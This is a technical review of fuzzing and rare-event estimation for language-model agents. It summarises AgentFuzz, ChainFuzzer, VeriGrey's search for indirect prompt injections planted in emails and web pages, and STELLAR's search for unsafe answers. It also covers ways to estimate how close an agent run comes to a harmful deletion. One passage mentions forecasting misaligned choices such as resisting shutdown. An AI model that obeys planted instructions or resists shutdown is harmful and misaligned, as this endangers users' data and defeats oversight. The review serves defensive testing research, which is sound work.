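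AgentFuzz may also have missed more vulnerabilities than its reported recall of 97%, or 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities, suggests. Liu and colleagues found the one it missed by inspecting a random sample of 83 of the 794 operations that AgentFuzz had not flagged. AgentFuzz missed it because it tests single prompts, and the agent stored the harmful text during one message and passed it to the operation only during the next. If one in 83 is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities among the 794 operations, though a single case allows only a very rough estimate.

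To find out which parts of the tool matter, they removed them one at a time:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full AgentFuzz | 34 |
| Seeds chosen by distance, without the semantic score | 27 |
| Seeds chosen at random | 26 |
| First prompts only, without mutation | 25 |
| Generic first prompts instead of tailored ones | 19 |

Choosing seeds by distance found one more vulnerability than choosing them at random. The paper reports no repeated runs, so that difference could easily be luck. Adding the semantic score found seven more. No version used the semantic score without distance, so the experiment can't show how much distance adds to it, though the weights in the formula suggest it is probably very little.

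Most of the vulnerabilities in the table also seem to have needed no search, since the first prompts alone exposed 25. Mutating randomly chosen seeds raised this to only 26, whereas mutating the seeds with the best full score raised it to 34. Choosing seeds well matters more here than in ordinary fuzzing because every run has to wait for a language model. At ten seconds per run, five minutes allow only 30 runs. The gain may be somewhat smaller on other agents, though, because Liu and colleagues tuned the weights on some of the same applications.

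Meaning probably works as a distance here because the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions. If two tools have similar names, a small change in the prompt may switch the model from one to the other. The same score would be much less useful for telling harmful calls from harmless ones. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's only backup can leave the same function names in the trace, and then the language model has no way to tell them apart.

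### Chains of tools

An agent can reach some dangerous operations only by using several tools in sequence. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but the agent ends up running code written by a stranger.

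ChainFuzzer builds chains of tools by starting from those whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation and working backward to the tools that could supply those inputs. One tool may return a value that the next takes as an argument, or write data to a file or database that another tool reads later. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would involve. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found 183 entirely correct.

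For each chain, a language model writes a request asking the agent to carry out the steps in order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and compares the trace with the chain. If the agent left out a step or used the wrong file, a language model explains what went wrong, and ChainFuzzer makes a small change to the request and tries again. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row.

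This procedure resembles the way UAFuzz checks events in order, but it uses no numerical distance. A distance would help a fuzzer choose a seed but wouldn't show what to change in it. The explanation shows what to change, so ChainFuzzer, unlike AFLGo, doesn't have to rely on random changes.

On the 200 chains, correcting the requests raised the share of runs that followed the whole chain from 27.05% to 95.45%. Wu and colleagues then report these totals for 20 agents with 998 tools:

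| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools that contain a reachable dangerous operation | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a request that worked five times in a row | 2,213 |
| Vulnerabilities confirmed | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that need more than one tool | 302 |

The vulnerabilities were in 19 of the 20 agents. Without the step that corrects requests, ChainFuzzer found only 96. The whole search took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The difference between 2,213 and 365 is another case of reaching a target without triggering the vulnerability, since an agent can follow a chain to its end without passing harmful text to the dangerous operation.

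The 365 vulnerabilities don't show that ChainFuzzer is ten times as effective as AgentFuzz, even though the two studies share 13 applications. There are only 199 dangerous tools, which means many of the vulnerabilities must share a tool with others, and a developer who repaired one tool might remove several at once. Wu and colleagues confirmed the vulnerabilities with their own oracles and don't report how many the developers accepted.

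Because the requests spell out each step, the results show what a determined user can make an agent do, but not how often an ordinary request leads to the same chain. In 140 of the 365 cases, the harmful text came from outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, rather than the user's prompt. In those cases, ChainFuzzer alters the agent's environment only by adding an attacker's text, not by making a tool fail.

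### Rewarding new behaviour instead of nearness

VeriGrey, too, varies planted text. It tests agents for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Marcel Böhme and Abhik Roychoudhury helped develop AFLGo and later worked on VeriGrey, but unlike AFLGo, VeriGrey doesn't measure distance to a target. Like AFL, it rewards inputs that produce something new.

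In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that branch coverage is a poor measure of novelty for an agent. In an ordinary program, a new branch usually means new behaviour, but an agent can run much the same code whether the model decides to read a file or overwrite it, because the decision comes from the neural network. The argument also applies to graph distance. A query that lists a company's accounts and one that deletes them can go through the same database function, so both would be equally close to that function.

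VeriGrey instead records the sequence of tool calls in each run. It keeps a planted text as a seed if the agent responds with a sequence that no earlier run produced. The seed's energy, which is the number of new texts VeriGrey makes from it, goes up by one for a new tool, by one for a new step from one tool to another, and by one for a new sequence. For example, if the agent has so far only read emails and answered them, a text that makes it read an email, open a file and then answer meets all three conditions, so VeriGrey makes three new texts from it.

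What counts as a new sequence isn't entirely clear. According to the paper, the log identifies each call by the tool's name and its arguments. If VeriGrey compares both, two searches that differ by one word are different calls, and nearly every run would look new. Comparing only the names would avoid this, but then a five-dollar payment and a five-thousand-dollar payment would look the same.

Zhang and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. In each of 97 tests, the fuzzer kept the user's task fixed, varied the planted text, and ran the agent at most 100 times. They measured the share of the attacker's tasks that the agent carried out at least once. For comparison, they wrote a blackbox fuzzer modelled on an earlier tool whose code was not available.

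| Model in the agent | Blackbox fuzzer | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 33% is therefore the difference in percentage points for the model on which VeriGrey did best. Only part of that gain comes from the feedback, because VeriGrey also words its texts differently from the blackbox fuzzer. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the feedback and kept the wording, the share with GPT-4.1 fell from 70.7% to 59.6%, so the feedback accounts for about 11 of the 33 points.

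It helped most with the attacker's hardest tasks, raising the share from 21.6% to 43.3%. These tasks usually take several tool calls. If a text gets the agent to make only the first call and the resulting sequence is new, VeriGrey keeps the text and builds on it. A greybox fuzzer finds the word "bad!" in the same way. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a directed version, so it is still unknown whether using a distance to the attacker's goal would work even better.

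### Searching for bad answers

A failure can also lie in the answer itself. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) searches for requests that lead language-model applications to give unsafe or wrong answers. The team, most of whom work at the car maker BMW, tested language models on their own and assistants that recommend places to drivers.

STELLAR describes each request as a list of features. For a driver's request, these could be an Italian restaurant, a rating of at least 4, a polite tone and a missing word. A language model turns the list into a sentence, and the application answers it. An evolutionary algorithm then picks the requests with the worst answers, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and repeats the process.

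STELLAR ranks the requests by a score that falls as an answer gets closer to failure. In the safety tests, a language model judges each answer on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). In the navigation tests, one score rates the wording of the answer, and another compares the recommended place with the request, feature by feature. If the request was for another cuisine, a Chinese restaurant with the right rating scores higher than one with the wrong rating. This second score works like a branch distance because the program computes it from known values, while the safety score depends entirely on the judge.

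Scoring an answer seems to be harder for some models than classifying it. On 1,000 labelled answers, DeepSeek-V3 was the best judge at labelling answers safe or unsafe, with an F1 score of 0.80. When it scored answers from 0 to 1 instead, its F1 score fell to 0.40, the lowest of the seven models. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.79 on both tasks, so Sorokin and colleagues chose it for STELLAR. Its F1 score on the navigation answers was 0.71. But F1 only measures whether a judge puts answers in the right class. The search relies on an answer scored 0.4 being nearer to unsafe than one scored 0.6, which F1 doesn't show.

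STELLAR found on average 2.5 times, and at most 4.3 times, as many failures as the existing methods. Some of its advantage in the safety tests may come from mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, which guided the search and also, with a different prompt, judged which answers were failures. A search for answers that a model scores low will tend to find those the model wrongly rates as unsafe, while random search will not. Having people check a sample of the failures from both methods would show how large this effect is.

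The guided search also tended to find failures that were similar to each other. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods into clusters and counted the clusters each method found. On four of the six models in the safety tests, random search covered more clusters than STELLAR, for example 89% against 79% on DeepSeek-V3. On GPT-5-Chat, the model with the fewest failures, STELLAR covered slightly more, with 98% against 96%.

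### More failures or more kinds of failure

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) extends STELLAR to reward requests whose wording is far from that of earlier failures. The extended tool also regularly replaces some of the requests that didn't cause a failure with new ones. In the version described below, it draws several random candidates for each replacement and picks the one that differs most from the earlier failures.

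They ran more than a million tests on five systems. To compare the variety of failures, they drew the same number from each method before counting clusters, since a method with more failures would otherwise cover more clusters by chance. The table gives the results for four systems, averaged over the language models tested in each. The failure counts are totals for a two-hour search.

| System | Failures: guided | Failures: guided for variety | Failures: random | Clusters: guided | Clusters: guided for variety | Clusters: random |
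|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

On all four systems, rewarding variety led the search to find fewer failures but more kinds of them. On the fifth system, BMW's prototype for controlling functions such as windows and heating by voice, guidance made practically no difference. The search for variety found 147 failures on average, compared with 144 for random search.

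Across all five systems, a sample of failures from the plain guided search covered 72% of the clusters. Samples from the search that rewards variety and from random search each covered 78%, so rewarding variety only restored the variety lost through guidance. The search that rewards variety usually finds more failures than random search in the same time, so its complete results probably include more kinds of failure, but Sorokin and colleagues don't report how many clusters the complete results cover.

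Which search is better depends on what the tester needs. Many similar failures help a tester estimate how easily an application fails in one particular way, but a developer who wants to repair the application gains more from ten different failures than from a hundred versions of one. The clusters are only a rough guide to how different the failures are, because they group requests and answers by similar text rather than by cause. A request for a bar and a request for a hotel can fall into different clusters even if the assistant ignored the minimum rating in both.

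## Estimating how near an agent run came to an outcome

AgentFuzz ranks runs mainly by meaning and VeriGrey by novelty. Neither estimates how likely a harmless run was to end in the outcome, although that probability would be the natural measure of distance for an agent. It is easy to define but nearly impossible to calculate, so a tester has to choose among estimates that differ widely in reliability and in the computation they need.

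### The probability that the outcome follows

The history h of a run is everything that has happened up to some step, including the trace so far and the current state of the environment. V(h) is the probability that the outcome follows if the same agent continues from h and the tester injects no new faults. The distance is then

```
distance(h) = -log V(h)
```

Let V(h) be the probability that the agent reaches the outcome when it continues from history h. A tester who repeatedly restarted the agent from h would need 1/V(h) attempts on average to see the outcome once, and the distance from h to the outcome is the logarithm of that number. In base 10, V = 0.01 means 100 attempts on average and a distance of 2. The distance is 0 once the outcome has occurred and infinite if the outcome has become impossible.

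Suppose an agent has to free disk space by removing an old project folder. It should back up the folder, move it to the trash and empty the trash. The outcome is that the agent empties the trash while no backup exists. The backup tool fails in one run in ten. After a failure the agent usually tries again successfully or reports the problem, but one time in ten it moves the folder to the trash anyway. One in ten of those runs then empties the trash without a backup. With these invented numbers, here is a run that came close and recovered:

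| Point in the run | V | Distance (base 10) | Fewest tool calls to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: start | 0.001 | 3 | 2 |
| B: first backup failed | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| C: folder in the trash, no backup | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: second backup succeeded | 0 | infinite | none |

V at any point is the average of V after each possible next step, weighted by that step's probability. A run with a good backup can't lose the folder, so its V is 0, and V at A is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.001.

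A and B are both two calls from the outcome, but the outcome is ten times as likely from B. Step counts can also put histories in the wrong order. One agent may be a single call from emptying the trash without permission but never make that call, while another is five calls away and makes all five out of habit. The second agent is nearer to the outcome by V.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers the same quantity as a score for unfinished outputs and explains that nobody can compute it exactly, because the calculation has to add up every possible continuation. GPT-2, a small and old language model, chooses each token from 50,257 options, so even ten tokens allow about 10^47 sequences. At the start of a run, V is also the probability that the tester wants to know. However, a fuzzer mostly needs to rank unfinished runs correctly, which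 doesn't require exact values.

V doesn't account for how many calls a continuation takes. A history with V = 0.02 whose continuations reach or rule out the outcome within three calls is a better place to restart than one with V = 0.03 whose continuations take 200. Dividing V by the expected number of calls per continuation would correct this.

A more serious problem for fault injection is that V doesn't measure how easily a new fault would change it. Suppose that at C the tester makes the backup tool report success without writing anything. The agent then empties the trash in almost every continuation, and V rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. The same fault at A would have much the same effect, even though A is the farthest of the first three points from the outcome. So the best history to work on may be one with a small V that a single fault can raise a lot.

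### Continuing from a saved state

The most direct way to estimate V is to save the state at h, let the agent continue from it n times, and count the number of continuations, k, that reach the outcome. The estimate is k/n. With 100 continuations from C, the tester would see about ten deletions, and the estimate would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 100 from A, the tester would see no deletions about 90% of the time. If none of n continuations reaches the outcome, the tester can conclude only that V is probably below 3/n, so telling A apart from D takes thousands of continuations.

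Each continuation requires a partial agent run, and the tester has to restore everything that could affect it, including files, databases, the clock, the conversation and any notes the agent keeps. The tester can do this by restoring a snapshot of the whole environment. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which trains coding agents from mid-run states, instead replays the agent's saved responses through the same tools to rebuild the files and the conversation. Replay works only if the tools respond as they did the first time, and it repeats every real side effect, such as sending an email. Each continuation also needs fresh random choices, or they will all turn out the same.

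### Reaching a rare outcome in stages

Importance splitting makes continuation sampling practical for rare outcomes. It divides the path to the outcome into levels, each fairly likely to be reached from the one before, and multiplies the probabilities of these steps to estimate the probability of the outcome. The method dates to the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015).

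For an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000, a tester who runs the agent from the start each time needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one case, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. With the levels B, C and the deletion itself, each with probability 0.1, splitting goes like this:

1. The tester starts 100 runs and stops each one when the backup fails or the run ends. About ten reach B, and the tester saves their states.
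2. From those ten states, the tester starts another 100 partial runs, ten from each. About ten reach C.
3. The tester does the same from C, and about ten runs empty the trash.

After 300 partial runs, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the partial runs are independent and all states at a level have the same V, the relative standard error is about 54%. It would be 58% with the 3,000 full runs, so splitting achieves about the same precision with a tenth as many runs, most of them shorter. It also gives the tester about ten examples of the failure instead of three.

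This saving depends on how well the tester chooses the levels. *Approximating committor functions* (2026), on molecular simulation, requires that every path to the target cross all the levels in order. If some agents skip the backup, splitting on a failed backup would miss their deletions and underestimate the risk.

States at the same level should also have similar values of V. Suppose that V at C is 1 for one state in ten, where the agent wrongly believes that the backup succeeded, and 0 for the rest. The average is still 0.1, but about 35% of searches that save ten states would save none of the dangerous ones, and continuing from the saved states would then never lead to a deletion. Ranking states by V itself would avoid this. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes that ranking, which physicists call the committor, as optimal in theory but usually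 unknown.

A tester who can score unfinished runs can set the levels during testing. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, sets each level from the scores of the current samples, discards the samples below it and copies the rest. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly uses levels of rising severity, with prompts and responses as the samples.

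*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts and, at regular intervals, sorts them into groups by score. It copies texts in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate is right on average whatever the grouping. A score that groups the texts badly only makes the estimate less precise.

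In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a continuation that a classifier rated as toxic, about one in 80,000. The table compares the efficiency of different groupings with that of plain sampling:

| How the method grouped unfinished texts | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity classifier's score | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, later by the classifier (three versions) | 1.01 to 2.16 |

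The classifier rates only what has been written so far, and even a text that later turns toxic contains little toxic content early on. Splitting guided by this score was less than half as efficient as not splitting. The better groupings at most doubled the efficiency, compared with the tenfold saving in the ideal example.

Liu and colleagues also tested requests for harmful information on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing their method with others at the same budget of 1,024 samples. They didn't include plain sampling at that budget, but its expected standard deviation can be calculated from the rate of harmful answers. For disinformation requests, where that rate was 2.59%, plain sampling would have a standard deviation of about 0.50 percentage points, while their best method had a spread of 0.52 over five repetitions. For requests about illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, plain sampling would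 have a standard deviation of about 0.16, while their method had a spread of 0.07. If the published spreads are standard deviations, splitting improved precision only for the rarer event, where a tester would need it.

These experiments generated plain text, so the only state to save was the text so far. Testing agents would be closer to the method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which stores a checkpoint at each level with all the state needed to restart a simulator.

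### Learning from agents that fail more often

A trained predictor can estimate V without running the agent again. The tester collects past runs, labels each with its outcome, and trains a model to predict the label. Collecting the runs takes a lot of compute, but each prediction then takes almost none. However, a good agent rarely fails, so the training data contains hardly any failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this problem for two simulated agents, a driver that should avoid walls and a humanoid that should stay upright. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell in only about one episode in 110,000. The researchers therefore trained a predictor of failure risk on earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often. The tester draws a random sample of starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted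 risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

| Median results over five agents | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The search was 27 times as fast for the driver and 61 times as fast for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the conditions that had caused failures during training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for the driver, whose training used very few conditions that could occur in the test.

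The predictor also helped estimate how often the agents fail. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the tester needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driver, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

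Uesato and colleagues point out that the predictor only has to rank the conditions correctly. If it overestimates every risk by a factor of 100, the search makes the same choices. But the weaker agents used for training must fail in ways similar to the final agent. For language-model agents, a tester could train the predictor on runs of older or smaller models, but this similarity is questionable. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, older agents often cancelled a doubtful reservation when the tool reported two matches, while the three newest models never did. A predictor trained on the older agents would steer the fuzzer toward a fault that the newest models no longer show.

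This predictor also uses only the starting conditions, so a tester can use it to choose which task or fault to try, but not to estimate how close a particular run came to the outcome.

### Predicting failure partway through a run

Several groups have recently trained predictors on unfinished runs of language-model agents, mostly to stop failing runs early and reduce computing costs. They usually report the predictors' AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Published values often lie between 0.85 and 0.94.

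Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that these values mostly show that some tasks are harder than others. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easier task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the harder one 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, because it gives every run of that task the same risk.

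To measure the size of this effect, they used collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In the largest, with about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models, a predictor that saw the first few turns got these results:

| What the predictor saw | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
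| 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model failed the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the pairs behind the overall AUROC compare two runs of the same task and model, so a predictor can score well overall without ranking those pairs correctly. In another collection, with 67,000 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first twenty turns. In a third collection, covering 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Across these collections, early behaviour was less useful for predicting failure in stronger agents.

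The same-task figure is the relevant one for a fuzzer, because a search usually keeps the task and changes the faults. By that figure, early predictors would be little better than guessing. But a fuzzer can examine the whole trace after the run ends, and it can tolerate more mistakes than a tool that stops runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that early stopping is worthwhile only at a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. In a fuzzer, a wrongly ranked history only wastes some time.

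Runs may also be easier to tell apart when faults are injected than when they differ only by chance. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents correct or corrupted search results and trained a simple classifier on features of the first tool interaction, such as the word overlap between the question and the result. The classifier predicted later failures on held-out data, but it may partly have detected the corruption instead of the agent's reaction to it. Detecting the corruption would add little for a fuzzer, which already has a record of the faults it injected.

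Other results are more favourable to early prediction, but in all of them the predictor may just be recognising easy and hard tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activations after the first round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried similar probes on coding runs and got an average same-task AUROC of about 0.51, close to chance, but they used different tasks and models, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor that stops a run only when it is at least 90% confident was right about 84% of the runs it stopped on one benchmark and 90% on another. On a third, which simulates medical consultations, it was near chance but usually declined to predict.

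In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on coding runs and restarted the runs it predicted would fail. This raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. The share was 66.8% when the agent kept nothing from its first attempt, so nearly all the gain came from reusing parts of that attempt. The monitor also transferred to three other models, which supports training a monitor on one agent and using it to test another.

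The labels may be part of the problem. If a run fails at step 50, training on final outcomes labels step 3 as part of a failing run, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead counts steps as part of a failure only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected. In a clean-up run that ends in the deletion, that error would be moving the folder to the trash without a backup, so A and B would not count as part of the failure.

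*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each step between them, and uses it to predict how likely an agent is to break a safety rule. The chain can combine parts of different runs. If some past runs show what follows a failed backup and others show what follows a move to the trash, it can multiply these probabilities to estimate the chance that an agent deletes a folder without a backup, even if no run ever did. But it treats all runs that reach the same state alike, whatever happened earlier. For example, an agent will probably be more careful if the user's first message said the folder is irreplaceable, but a chain whose states leave out that message can't account for this.

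### Failure as a map of similar cases

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) estimates the risk of failure from written descriptions. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar values for nearby points, then estimates the risk at each point and how uncertain that estimate is. A language model proposes new tests, but in a set share of steps the Gaussian process overrides the language model's choice.

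Martin and colleagues tested this on a classifier of coloured digits and on a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. For the aircraft system, five categories, including weather and background, gave 1,440 possible descriptions. The search did best when failures followed a pattern, such as when one colour was missing from the classifier's training data. It did much worse when ten random combinations of digit and colour were missing. Letting the language model decide when to consult the statistical model worked less well than overriding its choices at a fixed rate.

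In principle, a tester could describe agent histories and faults in words and model them in the same way, with almost no computation per estimate. But *AutoODD* tested image-recognition systems, where snow and fog are similar in both wording and effect. Agent histories with similar wording may have different effects. "The backup finished and the agent emptied the trash" and "the backup failed and the agent emptied the trash" differ by one word, so a model that assumes similar texts carry similar risks could easily treat them as the same case.

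### The model's own probability of acting

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce. A tester who can read these probabilities can tell how likely the agent is to make a critical call next. This takes one evaluation of the model and no further runs, so the tester can measure even a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the agent to make the call.

This probability covers only the next action. At B, the probability of emptying the trash next is practically 0, because the folder isn't in the trash yet. At D, it is close to 1, because the backup has succeeded and emptying the trash is now correct, so the tester would have to multiply it by the probability that the action does harm. The agent can also write the same command in many ways, and a probability for one wording leaves out the others. If the agent reasons in text before it acts, most of the uncertainty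 may lie in that reasoning. To estimate the probability before the agent starts reasoning, a tester has to sample the reasoning, which is continuation sampling again.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They read it from the token probabilities where they can and otherwise sample 100 or more answers. Then they take the ten highest values in the test set and extrapolate to the highest value in a much larger set. Their rule fits well with the distance −log V, because it assumes that the distance of the nearest query shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold:

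| Queries | Distance of the nearest query (base 10) | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The measurements in the first two rows are invented, and the last two rows follow from the rule. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability.

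Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. They generated 100,000 system prompts and had a model choose between two actions in a described situation. On questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for a simpler forecast. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not show what a model would do. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. A tester could use their method to judge whether a thousand more random faults are worth trying, but a guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it changes the mix of faults as it runs.

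A tester who has token probabilities can also speed up continuation sampling with importance sampling. The tester samples runs from a model altered to produce the outcome much more often, then weights each run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The environment's own probabilities cancel out if it responds to both models in the same way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model by shifting its internal activations, while Yang and colleagues retrain it. Yang and colleagues report average efficiency gains of more than 800 times over plain sampling for their simplest events, in which a given token appears with a probability from 10^-7 to 10^-9. But they used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. Small differences between the two models multiply over every token, so the importance weights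 could become very unstable over an agent run of many thousands of tokens.

The model's confidence is easier to obtain, but it becomes informative very late in the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence in the last step of a research task with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Last-step confidence was 15 percentage points higher than that average in runs with a correct answer and 6 points lower in runs with a wrong one. Before the last step, confidence was a poor predictor of failure.

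### Judges, near misses and checklists

A tester can have a language model read the trace and rate how close the run came to the outcome from 0 to 10, instead of estimating a probability. This takes one model call per run and needs no training data or saved states. The rating can also reflect behavior that nobody listed in advance, such as an agent writing "the backup should be fine by now" without checking.

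However, a score of 6 has no fixed relation to V, and a scale with eleven steps can't distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Judges may also rate how alarming a trace looks instead of what is likely to follow, which also made the toxicity classifier a poor guide for unfinished stories. A tester can check this by continuing a sample of runs at each score and counting how many reach the outcome. If runs with a score of 8 don't reach it more often than runs with a score of 4, the score is useless for guiding a search.

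Engineers who test aircraft software have an obvious measure of a near miss. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation and gets a reward for each run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the event for a collision-avoidance system as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard reward, which in simplified form is

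```
reward = sum of log P(disturbance)
         + (0 if the event occurred, otherwise -d)
```

Here d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to the event. The sum of the logarithms is the log-probability of the whole series of disturbances, so the search favors plausible failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that this approach found several kinds of near collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, and that the results contributed to the system's certification.

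Even for aircraft, miss distance isn't the same as V. Two planes 2,000 feet apart on a collision course are in more danger than two planes 600 feet apart and flying away from each other. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to miss distance is the number of preconditions met, which a program can count from the trace and the environment with almost no computation. The deletion has three preconditions: no backup exists, the folder is in the trash, and the agent empties the trash.

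Like the automaton distance for the backup rule, this count doesn't account for how likely each step is, so the failed backup at B doesn't change it. If the tester has measured how often runs get from one stage to the next, as in splitting, they can count each missing stage as −log of that probability. The sum then estimates −log V, provided the stages cover every route to the outcome.

### Six estimates for one run

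The next table shows the main estimators' results for the clean-up run. The chances for continuation sampling follow from V, and the other estimates are invented to illustrate the weaknesses described above.

| Estimator | A: start | B: backup failed | C: in the trash, no backup | D: backup succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True V | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chance of seeing the outcome in 20 continuations | 2% | 18% | 88% | 0% |
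| Predictor trained on past runs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian process over descriptions | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model's probability of emptying the trash next | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Judge's score, 0 to 10 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Preconditions met, out of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Twenty continuations are enough to identify C, but usually not to tell A, B and D apart. The predictor's estimate changes after the failed backup but barely changes after the move to the trash, which few past runs contain. The Gaussian process gives C and D similar estimates because their descriptions are so similar. The action probability is highest at D, the one place where the outcome is impossible, so it would be useful only together with a check that no backup exists.

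The judge's scores rank the runs correctly but exaggerate the difference between A and B. The checklist also picks out C, but its count for D doesn't show that the first condition can no longer hold by the time the agent empties the trash. A program that treats a finished backup as ruling out the outcome would fix that.

As with the backup rule, a fuzzer should score every point of the run, not just its end, and keep the state with the highest estimate. The judge and the checklist take little enough compute for this, and both would give C the highest estimate. The tester could then run 20 continuations from C to check the choice, and would probably see an actual deletion.

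## Whether faults for agents can be aimed at an outcome

A tester who knows that a state is dangerous, such as a folder in the trash with no backup, still has to find faults that lead agents there. A fuzzer could search for them by changing fault schedules and keeping the ones that bring the agent closer to the deletion. This can work only if five premises hold:

1. A program can check whether the outcome occurred.
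2. Some graded signal appears before the outcome, so that a near miss looks different from an uneventful run.
3. Similar fault schedules give similar signals. Otherwise, changing a good seed is no better than drawing a new schedule at random.
4. Repeated runs of a schedule agree well enough for the fuzzer to rank its seeds.
5. Runs are cheap enough to make as many as the ranking needs.

No published study appears to have tested all five together, but fault-injection studies and searches of other kinds provide evidence on each.

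### Faults placed at random or by rule

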